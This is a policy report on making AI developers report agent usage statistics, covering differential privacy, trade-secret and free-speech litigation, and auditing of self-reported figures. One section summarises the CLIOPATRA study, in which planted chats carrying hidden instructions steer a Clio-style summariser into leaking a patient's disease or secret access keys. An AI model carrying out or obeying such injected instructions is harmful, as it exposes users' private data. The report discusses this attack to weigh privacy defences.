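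Requiring a minimum number of users for each published category protects privacy but hides rare uses. If the minimum is 100 users and only 12 people use agents to move dangerous laboratory chemicals, the report will omit this use or merge it into a broader category such as "laboratory work". A regulator would probably want to know about it more than about common uses such as formatting spreadsheets.

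A minimum group size also doesn't prevent someone from working out one bank's figure by subtraction. If a report gives totals for 20 banks and for the same 20 plus one more, both groups pass a minimum of ten, but the difference between the totals is the added bank's figure. A minimum also doesn't help if one customer in a group of 100 makes 95% of the calls, because the total is then almost that customer's own figure.

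Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That seems reasonable for frustration, but a withheld category such as "asked about bankruptcy" would need more care.

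### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that the published results would look much the same with or without any one person's data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*:

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

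A lower value of the privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding someone's record makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that the data included the record could become at most 23% sure after seeing the results.

For counts, a common method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. The standard deviation of the noise depends on *k*, the most that one user can add to the count:

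$$\text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,k}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 1, a count needs noise of about 1.4 if each user can add only one to it, and about 707 if each user can add 500 tool calls. Many users would reach 500, since that takes about a dozen typical Claude Code sessions. The company has to choose a cap on each user's calls in advance and ignore any above it. A lower cap reduces the noise but undercounts the heaviest users.

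The true figures in this table are invented.

| Published figure | True figure | Most that one user can add | Noise when ε is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 700 million | 500 | 707 |
| Tool calls that move dangerous chemicals | 300 | 500 | 707 |
| Users whose agents move dangerous chemicals | 12 | 1 | 1.4 |

The noise makes no practical difference to the count of 700 million, but it might turn the count of 300 into 1,000 or even a negative number. Counting users instead of calls largely solves this. From a published figure of 11 or 13 users, a regulator could still see that the activity exists and is rare, whereas a minimum group size of 100 would have hidden it.

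Protecting a whole company takes more noise than protecting one person. If each of the 21 banks can contribute at most 100,000 calls, the noise has to be about 141,000 calls. This would hide the 60,000 calls that subtraction exposed, but it equals 11% of the sector's total. Noise of this size has little effect on national totals but would seriously distort tables for small sectors with a few large customers.

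Regular reports weaken the protection because their ε values add up. If a user's data appears in four quarterly reports, each with an ε of 1, the total for the year is 4, and the factor of 2.7 becomes 55. To keep the annual total at 1, the company would have to set ε to 0.25 each quarter, which raises the noise on tool calls from 707 to about 2,800.

### Uses that nobody expected

Software can find categories of use that a company had not thought to count, but a category's name may itself identify someone. A differentially private system therefore publishes a category only if the number of users in it, plus random noise, passes a threshold. When ε is 1 and δ is one in 100,000, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 11 if each user counts towards one category and 55 if each can count towards five. With the threshold of 11, a new and dangerous use with five users would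 have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being published.

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by having a model suggest further categories from its general knowledge. In tests on public chatbot conversations, their method answered factual questions about the data more accurately than the best existing method, by an average of nearly 13 percentage points. A model could probably suggest "agents that probe other companies' networks", but it would still miss a use that nobody has imagined.

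### Experiments on chatbot summaries

Liu and colleagues built Urania as a differentially private alternative to Clio and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. Urania captured 72% of the topics in the copy's summaries at its weakest privacy setting but only 8% at its strongest, which still had a combined ε of about 5. Much of the loss came from the software that groups conversations, so improving it might narrow the gap.

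An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but some of Urania's were too vague to be useful. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Urania summarized the conversation as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Even so, Google has used Urania on real conversations with its Nano Banana image tool, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), so the method is practical for at least some live products.

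Liu and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell from the summaries if one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 200 runs for each system. The test also involved no attempt to manipulate the system.

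Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried a much stronger attack in *CLIOPATRA*. For each of 100 invented patients, they ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus the patient's medical chat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted similar chats containing hidden instructions. These were meant to make Clio group them with the patient's chat and reveal the disease in its summary.

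When the copy used Claude models, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17% of patients and was right every time. With Qwen models, it named one for 65% and was almost always right. An attacker who guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22% of patients but couldn't tell which guesses were correct.

The attack was much less effective on larger datasets. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the disease for 26% of patients when the system analysed 1,000 chats, but for only 2% when it analysed 100,000, which is still a serious failure for those two patients. Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease across the four model families tested.

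In another test, closer to how people use coding agents, the attacker recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented requests to build an app. Each request told the model to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the requests unusually easy to attack.

Differential privacy made the attacker less accurate. When Urania used Claude models and an ε of 25, only 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee at that setting offers almost no protection, because it allows a single record to make a result about 72 billion times as likely. The noise evidently helped more than the guarantee implies, although the attacker was still always right when Urania used Qwen models and an ε of 50.

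### Whether the attack would work on live data

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the chats would have to be picked in a random sample and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so those researchers or people they know could learn the details beforehand.

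Sampling is probably the best of these protections. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 19,600, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 400 chance of being included. A rule requiring companies to analyse every session would remove this protection.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify someone from the published results. The team identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise its minimum group sizes, which will hide more of the rare uses. The data excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the audit provides little evidence on whether a report on agents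 would protect business customers' privacy.

### Surveillance at work

Detailed logs can reveal individual employees' performance to their managers even if the data never leaves the company. *Tracing the Messy Middle*, the November 2026 paper that proposes a record format for coding agents, gives the example of a senior engineer who fixes a type of bug in two or three requests and a junior one who averages nine and abandons three attempts. Hou and colleagues want companies to use such records for coaching, but a manager could also use them to decide whom to dismiss.

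They propose several safeguards:

- Programmers choose whether to take part and can withdraw.
- No reported figure covers a group so small that it reveals an individual.
- Managers see only aggregates, while coaching data goes to the programmers.
- Companies limit how long they keep raw transcripts.
- Companies may not use the figures to rank individuals.

Hou and colleagues have not tested these safeguards, and a reporting law could conflict with some of them. If employees could opt out, the company's intervention rate would cover only those who did not. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping some logs also limits how soon companies can delete them. Instead of allowing opt-outs, a law could require companies to count everyone's interventions but forbid managers to see individual figures. This would also help keep the statistics accurate, because staff who expect their manager to count refusals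 as lost time may start approving actions they would otherwise have stopped.

Chan and colleagues have a broader concern about power. As people delegate more to agents, the few companies that run those agents can watch more of people's activity, and governments or the companies could abuse this access for surveillance. One remedy Chan and colleagues suggest is a data trust, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the records.

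### Raw logs and published totals

Privacy is a strong objection to sharing raw logs, even with names removed. In the Cliopatra tests, models told to leave out identifying information still included the user's disease in 39% to 73% of their summaries of individual chats. An agent's log may also contain passwords, customers' files and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. A regulator that routinely collected such logs would create a new target for thieves and a new means of surveillance.

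The privacy objection is much weaker for national figures, such as the number of agent runs or the share of runs that a person interrupted. These figures contain no free text that a planted instruction could alter, and adding noise can hide any one user's contribution. The risk increases as companies break the figures down by sector, region and type of task. Privacy is therefore a good reason to limit the number of breakdowns and to count the users in the rare ones, but not to withhold the national figures.

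Withholding totals also doesn't protect anyone from the company that holds the logs. A reporting duty could increase that risk if it led companies to keep records they would otherwise delete. A rule could avoid this by letting companies keep only running counts, though an auditor would then have less to check.

Privacy protections make errors harder to find. In the pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers received only categories and percentages, and nobody could read the conversations to check these results. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

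A regulator could receive totals routinely and request particular logs only when something looked wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records.

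## Trade secret, competition and free speech objections

Companies also object on their own behalf that publishing usage figures might help their competitors. In the United States, they can argue that compulsory reporting violates their right to free speech. Both objections are much stronger against some figures than others.

### What a rival could learn

A developer might report that law firms ran its agents 300,000 times in one quarter and 100,000 times in the next, just after a competitor released a legal agent. The competitor would learn that its product is probably winning customers. It would learn much less from an overall intervention rate of 5%, because that figure combines many products and customers.

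Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosures about agents used inside AI companies could expose how a developer organises its research or alert rivals to an entirely new use. Disclosing how internal models are related could also reveal a new training run well before the resulting model is released.

| Figure | What a rival could learn | Similar information already public |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by industry | Where the developer is gaining or losing customers | Software's share of tool calls on Anthropic's API |
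| Computing power for internal research | The developer's research priorities and pace | OpenAI's 59.2% cut in computing for experiments on one class of model |
| New types of use | A product idea to copy | Anthropic's examples of unusual tool calls |
| Run length and intervention rate | Roughly how much customers trust the agent | Anthropic's figures for Claude Code |

Companies also release sensitive information when it makes them look good. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from its Mythos Preview model, and that OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Competitors can learn from these disclosures where agents are useful in AI development. A developer that volunteers such information will struggle to argue that a count of interruptions is too sensitive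 to publish.

Some of the resistance is about reputation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might not want to reveal how little oversight its agents receive, because this could attract attention from the public or regulators. But trade secret law protects information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't know it. Disclosing that experts review 2% of its agents' code may embarrass a company without helping its competitors.

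### Delay, rounding and confidential filing

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators and auditors information about how models are related, then publishing it after a short delay. The delay protects a secret that expires when the new model comes out, but it works less well for customer mix, which changes slowly. If hospitals account for 30% of a developer's agent runs in January, the share is probably similar in July, so a six-month delay hides little.

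Rounding can mislead readers about trends. Suppose developers report the share of their computing power that goes to internal research in bands of 20 percentage points. A rise from 39% to 41% moves a company into a higher band and may look dramatic, while a rise from 41% to 59% doesn't show. Rounding is more useful for hiding the exact size of a customer group.

Confidential reporting to regulators, or to outside experts who sign non-disclosure agreements, is the best remedy for objections to disclosing computing power and customer mix, because the recipient gets the exact figures immediately. The public sees none of them, however, so confidential reporting would be a poor default for figures that companies already advertise.

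### Whether disclosure would speed up the race

Charnock and colleagues consider the risk from transparency minimal overall, but they single out computing power as a figure that could encourage rivals to race.

Disclosure could also calm competitors. If they believe that a company devotes 80% of its computing power to automated research when the true figure is 40%, publishing the true figure removes a reason to hurry. Nobody has measured whether disclosure calms competitors more than it alarms them. Anthropic has already announced that Claude leads 26% of its AI research, which probably alarms competitors more than the share of agent runs that a person interrupted would.

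Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers might use weaker competitors as an excuse. A company whose experts review 20% of agents' changes might see that a rival reviews 10% and decide it is doing enough. Regulators could discourage this by judging each company against the risks of its own agents instead of against the industry average.

### Trade secrets in court

Waymo's suit against California's motor vehicle department is the closest case from the self-driving industry, though it concerned an application for a deployment permit rather than statistics. Someone had requested the application, which described how Waymo's cars performed basic driving tasks and worked with support staff. According to Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets*, Waymo wanted to redact even the department's own questions.

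The department told Waymo that it would release everything unless a court stopped it, then did not oppose Waymo's request for an injunction. The Sacramento County Superior Court granted the request in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). The judge relied on Waymo's detailed declarations about its secrets and found no evidence that withholding them would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The person who had requested the records never appeared in court, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) describes as a key factor. Because nobody argued for disclosure, the case is weak evidence of how a contested claim over usage figures would end. California continued to publish Waymo's test miles and disengagements.

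*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose when a South Dakota newspaper asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because disclosure was unlikely to cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial information is "confidential" under the federal Freedom of Information Act at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

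A federal agency that promised to keep agent statistics private could therefore refuse a journalist's request for them, even if publication would do companies little harm. But the ruling doesn't prevent Congress from making the figures public. A company would also struggle to claim that it customarily keeps its run lengths private after publishing them in a blog post.

Companies can also argue that publishing a trade secret takes their property without compensation. The main recent test of this argument is a challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rises by 10% or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, revenue and profit, among other things. Oregon publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release.

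The industry group PhRMA argued that any release under that exception would be an unconstitutional taking. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, unanimously rejected this argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues on free speech, reasoned that Oregon's trade secret laws had long had a public interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. A law that specifies from the start which agent figures will become public should therefore be easier to defend against a takings claim than one that promises secrecy and later withdraws it. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the outcome of that request is unconfirmed as of December 2026.

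### How redaction can go too far

Oregon's experience also shows how often companies will claim secrecy if the law lets them. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had never published any of the information claimed as secret.

California's SB 53 also lets AI developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Redaction works well for a long safety document because readers can still use the rest, but removing four figures from a table of five agent statistics would leave almost nothing.

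A reporting law could list a few figures that companies may not redact, such as total runs and the overall intervention rate for each product. It could require a company to explain to the regulator how a competitor would use any other figure before redacting it. This would take more staff than Oregon's system, but companies would be less likely to claim secrecy automatically.

### The American test for compelled speech

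The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts decide how strictly to examine a disclosure law mainly by the kind of speech it requires.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. It covers required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, which must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (Mann and Polster, 2026) gives the example of New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus, which a federal appeals court upheld under this test.

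Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other commercial speech. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary, according to FindLaw's summary of the Oregon case. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most non-commercial speech, and few laws survive it.

Companies have argued that reports to regulators are not commercial speech, because they are usually not part of a sale. This objection could apply to a count of agent runs, even though such a count looks much like the calorie count on a menu, which is part of a sale. Filing the report confidentially would not necessarily avoid the objection, because the company would still have to write it.

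### Why X won in California and lost in New York

California required large social media companies to report twice a year on six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment. Each company had to say whether and how it defined each category, and how many items it had flagged, acted on and restored after appeals. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

California's AB 587 required companies to file reports on their content policies. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which says that every report had to detail a company's policies and actions on "certain state-specified categories of content". A trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that the reports merely described existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed,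 holding that these provisions compelled non-commercial speech and were likely to fail strict scrutiny.

The ruling covered the counts too, so putting a disclosure in numbers does not make it lawful. But counting disinformation posts requires deciding which posts are disinformation, which people disagree about strongly, while counting tool calls requires no such judgement. The court did not decide whether California could ask how platforms' automated systems enforce their rules and when people review the results. That question is much closer to one about agents' autonomy.

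X made similar arguments against a comparable New York law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, but a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed its suit on August 26, 2026 (Stempel, 2026). The ruling is encouraging for New York's other disclosure laws, including those on AI. But it is a trial court's decision, and as of December it is unconfirmed whether X has appealed.

### Numbers, narratives and other people's conduct

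The Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's drug reports differently from California's social media reports because the Oregon reports contained economic information about particular products on the market. It classified them as commercial speech and upheld the reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. The requirement included a written explanation of why a price had risen, so a law can sometimes require more than numbers.

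Judge Bea dissented over the duty to disclose pricing strategy, which he considered non-commercial speech, but he accepted the duties to report a drug's price, time on the market and total sales revenue. So all three judges agreed that a state could require companies to report some plain figures about a product.

On November 9, 2026, a court drew a finer distinction in a ruling on two California climate laws. One law requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions in three groups. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. The other law requires companies to report how climate change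 threatens their finances.

The court declined to block the first two groups because it considered them factual and relevant to investors. It found the Scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional because other companies' emissions are too loosely connected to the reporting company's own business. It also rejected the financial risk reports because they require predictions and subjective judgements (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)). These findings are preliminary, and the decision was 2–1. Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reporting because he thought a company's emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. The deadline for requesting a rehearing was November 23, but whether anyone requested one is unconfirmed.

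According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the US Chamber of Commerce said that the climate disclosures were not "closely tethered" to a product because they applied to "every product". A law on agents would be harder to challenge on this ground if it required Anthropic, for example, to report on runs of Claude Code rather than give a single total for everything it sells.

### xAI's challenge to an AI disclosure law

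The most direct test for AI companies is xAI's lawsuit to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI argued that the law compels speech, takes its property and is unconstitutionally vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes xAI's claims that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry".

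According to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), the company also argued that consumers don't care about training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich reply that the summary is the equivalent of an ingredient label and doesn't require developers to reveal source code or model weights. Both sides could make similar arguments about agent statistics. Most consumers probably don't want to know an agent's intervention rate, but a business deciding whether to let the agent make payments might.

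In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026), and he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A developer challenging a reporting rule for agents would be wise to show exactly how a competitor could use each number.

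The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug price and climate rulings. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The level of scrutiny the courts apply could matter more than whether xAI wins. The company wants strict scrutiny, while the trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny. California and its supporters want a more lenient test, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's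 SB 315, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

### Which agent figures would be safest

No court has ruled on a duty to report how independently AI agents work. The table compares possible duties with the closest rulings in the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere could disagree.

| Possible duty | Closest comparison | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
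| Count runs and interruptions for a named product | Oregon's drug price and revenue figures | Strong, because the figures are factual and concern a product on sale |
| Count runs by the developer's internal agents | A company's own emissions | Fairly strong, though investors' interest may be the only commercial link |
| Report how customers review agents' work outside the product | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Weak |
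| Assess whether human oversight is adequate | Climate risk reports | Weak |

The third duty would also be impractical, because developers usually can't see that review. Requiring deployers by law to report their own approvals would avoid both problems.

Counts can also depend on hidden judgements. Software can record how many times users pressed stop, but someone has to decide how many of those stops prevented a harmful action. A company required to report the second figure could object that the state was forcing it to criticise its own product. A regulator could instead collect the number of stops and a sample of the stopped actions, then decide for itself which of those were harmful.

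Legislators should also make sure that one unlawful question doesn't invalidate the whole report. In the Oregon case, PhRMA's free speech arguments for summary judgment addressed only the duty to explain price increases. But the trial judge struck down the entire reporting requirement because he thought the state had waited too long to raise whether the rest could stand alone. The appeals court didn't reverse his 2024 decision until August 2025. California's emissions law has a clause that keeps its other provisions in force if a court strikes one down. With a similar clause, an agent reporting law could still require counts of runs and interruptions if a court struck down its question about adequate oversight.

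## Checking whether self-reported statistics are true

A reporting law that survives these legal challenges would still rely on figures that companies calculate from their own records. A figure can be wrong because someone made a mistake, because the company chose a convenient definition, or because the company is hiding something. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss the others.

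### A mistake, a definition and a falsehood

Academics spent two years studying misinformation with data from Facebook on how people interacted with links on its site. In September 2021, the company admitted that the data covered only about half of its US users. That half had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes the Washington Post, reports that Facebook left out the rest by accident and apologised to about three dozen researchers. The Independent reports that Fabio Giglietto, an outside researcher, found the error.

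A similar mistake could easily happen with agents. Suppose that users interrupt the agent in 60 of 1,000 sessions, and a faulty filter drops 400 sessions that had no interruptions. The reported rate rises from 6% to 10%, even though every remaining record is correct.

A company can also get a different number from correct records by changing a definition. For example, Stripchat counted its monthly EU users in a way that gave about 31 million, half the European Commission's figure. That count would have exempted the site from the DSA's strictest duties.

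Definitions can mislead even when they don't flatter the company. Facebook's data included only links that at least 100 users had shared publicly. People who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other news, so this cut-off overstated fake news' share of clicks by as much as four times. For example, suppose fake news gets 1% of all clicks. If 80% of those clicks but only 20% of other clicks are on links that meet the cut-off, fake news makes up 3.9% of clicks in the dataset. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* repeated the analysis after Facebook's admission and still found that the cut-off inflated the share.

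The robotaxi company Cruise submitted a false report about a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. One of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, failed to detect the woman underneath, and then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Federal rules required Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. Its description left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

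On the day Cruise filed the report, its employees also gave the regulator, NHTSA, a video showing the dragging. But the company did not correct its account, even in another report ten days after the accident. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), and CarPro reports that the company also had to submit a plan for complying with crash reporting rules.

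The video made the omission easy to prove. A regulator that receives only an agent's intervention rate has no comparable evidence, so it needs access to the underlying logs.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Many agent statistics depend on an AI model's reading of transcripts, which adds another source of honest error. In Anthropic's study, Claude judged that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it said that nobody was involved, but it sometimes said that a person was involved when nobody was. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the transcripts.

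If the classifier's error rates are known, an analyst can correct the figure:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{reported share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of calls with a person involved that the classifier labels correctly. Specificity is the share of calls *without* a person that it labels correctly. Claude's "nobody involved" labels were nearly always right, so it must have overlooked few people, and its sensitivity should be close to 1. If its specificity were 0.8, which is only an assumption, the true share would be:

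$$\frac{0.73+0.8-1}{1+0.8-1}=\frac{0.53}{0.8}\approx 66\%$$

In 1,000 calls, about 662 would involve a person, and Claude would label all of them correctly. It would also wrongly label 20% of the other 338, or about 68 calls, as involving a person, for a reported total of 730. The true share would be 70% if the specificity were 0.9, and 46% if it were 0.5.

Improving the classifier can also create a false trend. If specificity improved from 0.8 to 0.9 and people supervised their agents as before, the reported share would fall from 73% to just under 70%. A company should run the old and new classifiers on the same data whenever it switches.

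Small errors matter far more for rare events. Anthropic's classifier labelled 0.8% of actions as irreversible. If it mislabelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible and missed no irreversible ones, the true share would be 0.3%, and most of the labelled actions would be mistakes. If it instead caught only half of the irreversible actions and mislabelled no reversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

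The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. Suppose an auditor finds 100 calls with no person involved, and the classifier labels 80 of them correctly. Allowing for sampling error, its specificity could be between about 0.71 and 0.87, so the corrected share could be between 62% and 69%. Anthropic can't inspect its customers' data by hand, for privacy reasons, and validates the classifier on internal data where possible. The classifier's error rates may differ on customers' transcripts. The formula also can't account for approvals that people give outside the transcript, which would raise the true share.

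### What a sample of 300 records can establish

An auditor can estimate how many records are wrong by drawing some at random and comparing each with the original transcript. If 1% of a company's records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors:

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 records can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. These limits are practically the same for a million records or a billion, so the check takes little work even for a very large company. But the auditor has to choose the records, because a company could choose ones it knows are accurate.

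An error rate of up to 1% is acceptable when checking a figure such as 73%, but too high for a figure such as one blocked action in 47,000. To show that the error rate is no higher than one in 47,000, an auditor would have to check about 141,000 records and find no errors. Sampling blocked and unblocked actions separately is more efficient, because the auditor can then check a few hundred blocks without reading millions of ordinary actions.

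Sampling would not have caught Facebook's error, because the records that researchers received could all have been accurate even if others were missing. To find missing records, an auditor has to start from a source other than the developer's log. For example, the auditor could ask customers for 300 of their own agent transcripts and check whether those runs appear in the log. Hou and colleagues compared two sources this way and found that one had recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests.

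### Other ways to check

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of logs | Wrong labels and values | Missing records, and most rare errors |
| Billing records | Unreported activity that customers paid for | Internal agents, and whether anyone supervised the work |
| Computing records | Large amounts of unreported activity, including internal use | What the agents did, and use on other companies' hardware |
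| Independent telemetry | Figures that don't match customers' own data | Customers who don't share data, and events the product doesn't record |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes and deletions | False entries, and events nobody logged |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate omissions, including agents that were never logged | Problems that staff don't know about or are afraid to report |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, but they discourage lying | Undetected falsehoods, and misleading definitions that the law allows |

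Billing records are useful for checking a developer's report because customers complain if the company overcharges them, and undercharging costs it money. If a developer charged for 60 trillion tokens in a quarter but the runs in its report account for only 45 trillion, a quarter of the tokens need an explanation. Some may come from ordinary chatbot use. The check works less well for customers with a flat monthly subscription, because their bills don't show how much they used the agent.

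Computing records can also cover internal agents, but they are a less precise check. A change in model or hardware can alter the amount of computation per run, so the records are better for detecting that a report omits a whole cluster of machines than for confirming the number of runs.

Jellyfish Research's study of Claude Code is an example of independent telemetry, because Anthropic doesn't control the analysis. But Jellyfish defines a turn in its own way, as "a sequence of consecutive CLI interactions bounded by human input" (the CLI is the text window where a programmer types commands). If its turn lengths differed from Anthropic's, an auditor would first have to rule out different definitions and different customers as the cause. The telemetry also comes from Anthropic's software, so both companies would miss any event that Claude Code failed to record.

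Tamper-evident logs make it hard to change the records later. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the company sends its latest hash to an auditor each night, it can't rewrite last month's log without detection, because the hashes would no longer match. The hash doesn't reveal what the log contains, so the company can send it without exposing customers' data. But if the company left a group of agents out of the log from the start, this check wouldn't detect the omission.

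An employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that those agents exist. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff think that talking to them is risky.

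How well a penalty deters false reporting depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. If a company has a 10% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer. Raising the chance of detection through random audits might deter more false reporting than raising the fine. A rule should also treat prompt corrections leniently, or companies that discover an honest mistake will have a reason to hide it.

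### California's rules for AI auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could create a profession of AI auditors, though neither requires any company to have its usage statistics checked.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire these auditors. An auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

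Applicants must tell the state which metrics and methods they plan to use. One could propose recalculating intervention rates from logs and another could choose a different method, because the law doesn't set a common one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have required the state to develop standards for assessing AI systems. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. The organisations' annual reports to the state must summarise their methods, not their findings about particular companies.

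AB 1405 is stricter about who can be an auditor. From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California must first join a public register. Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General.

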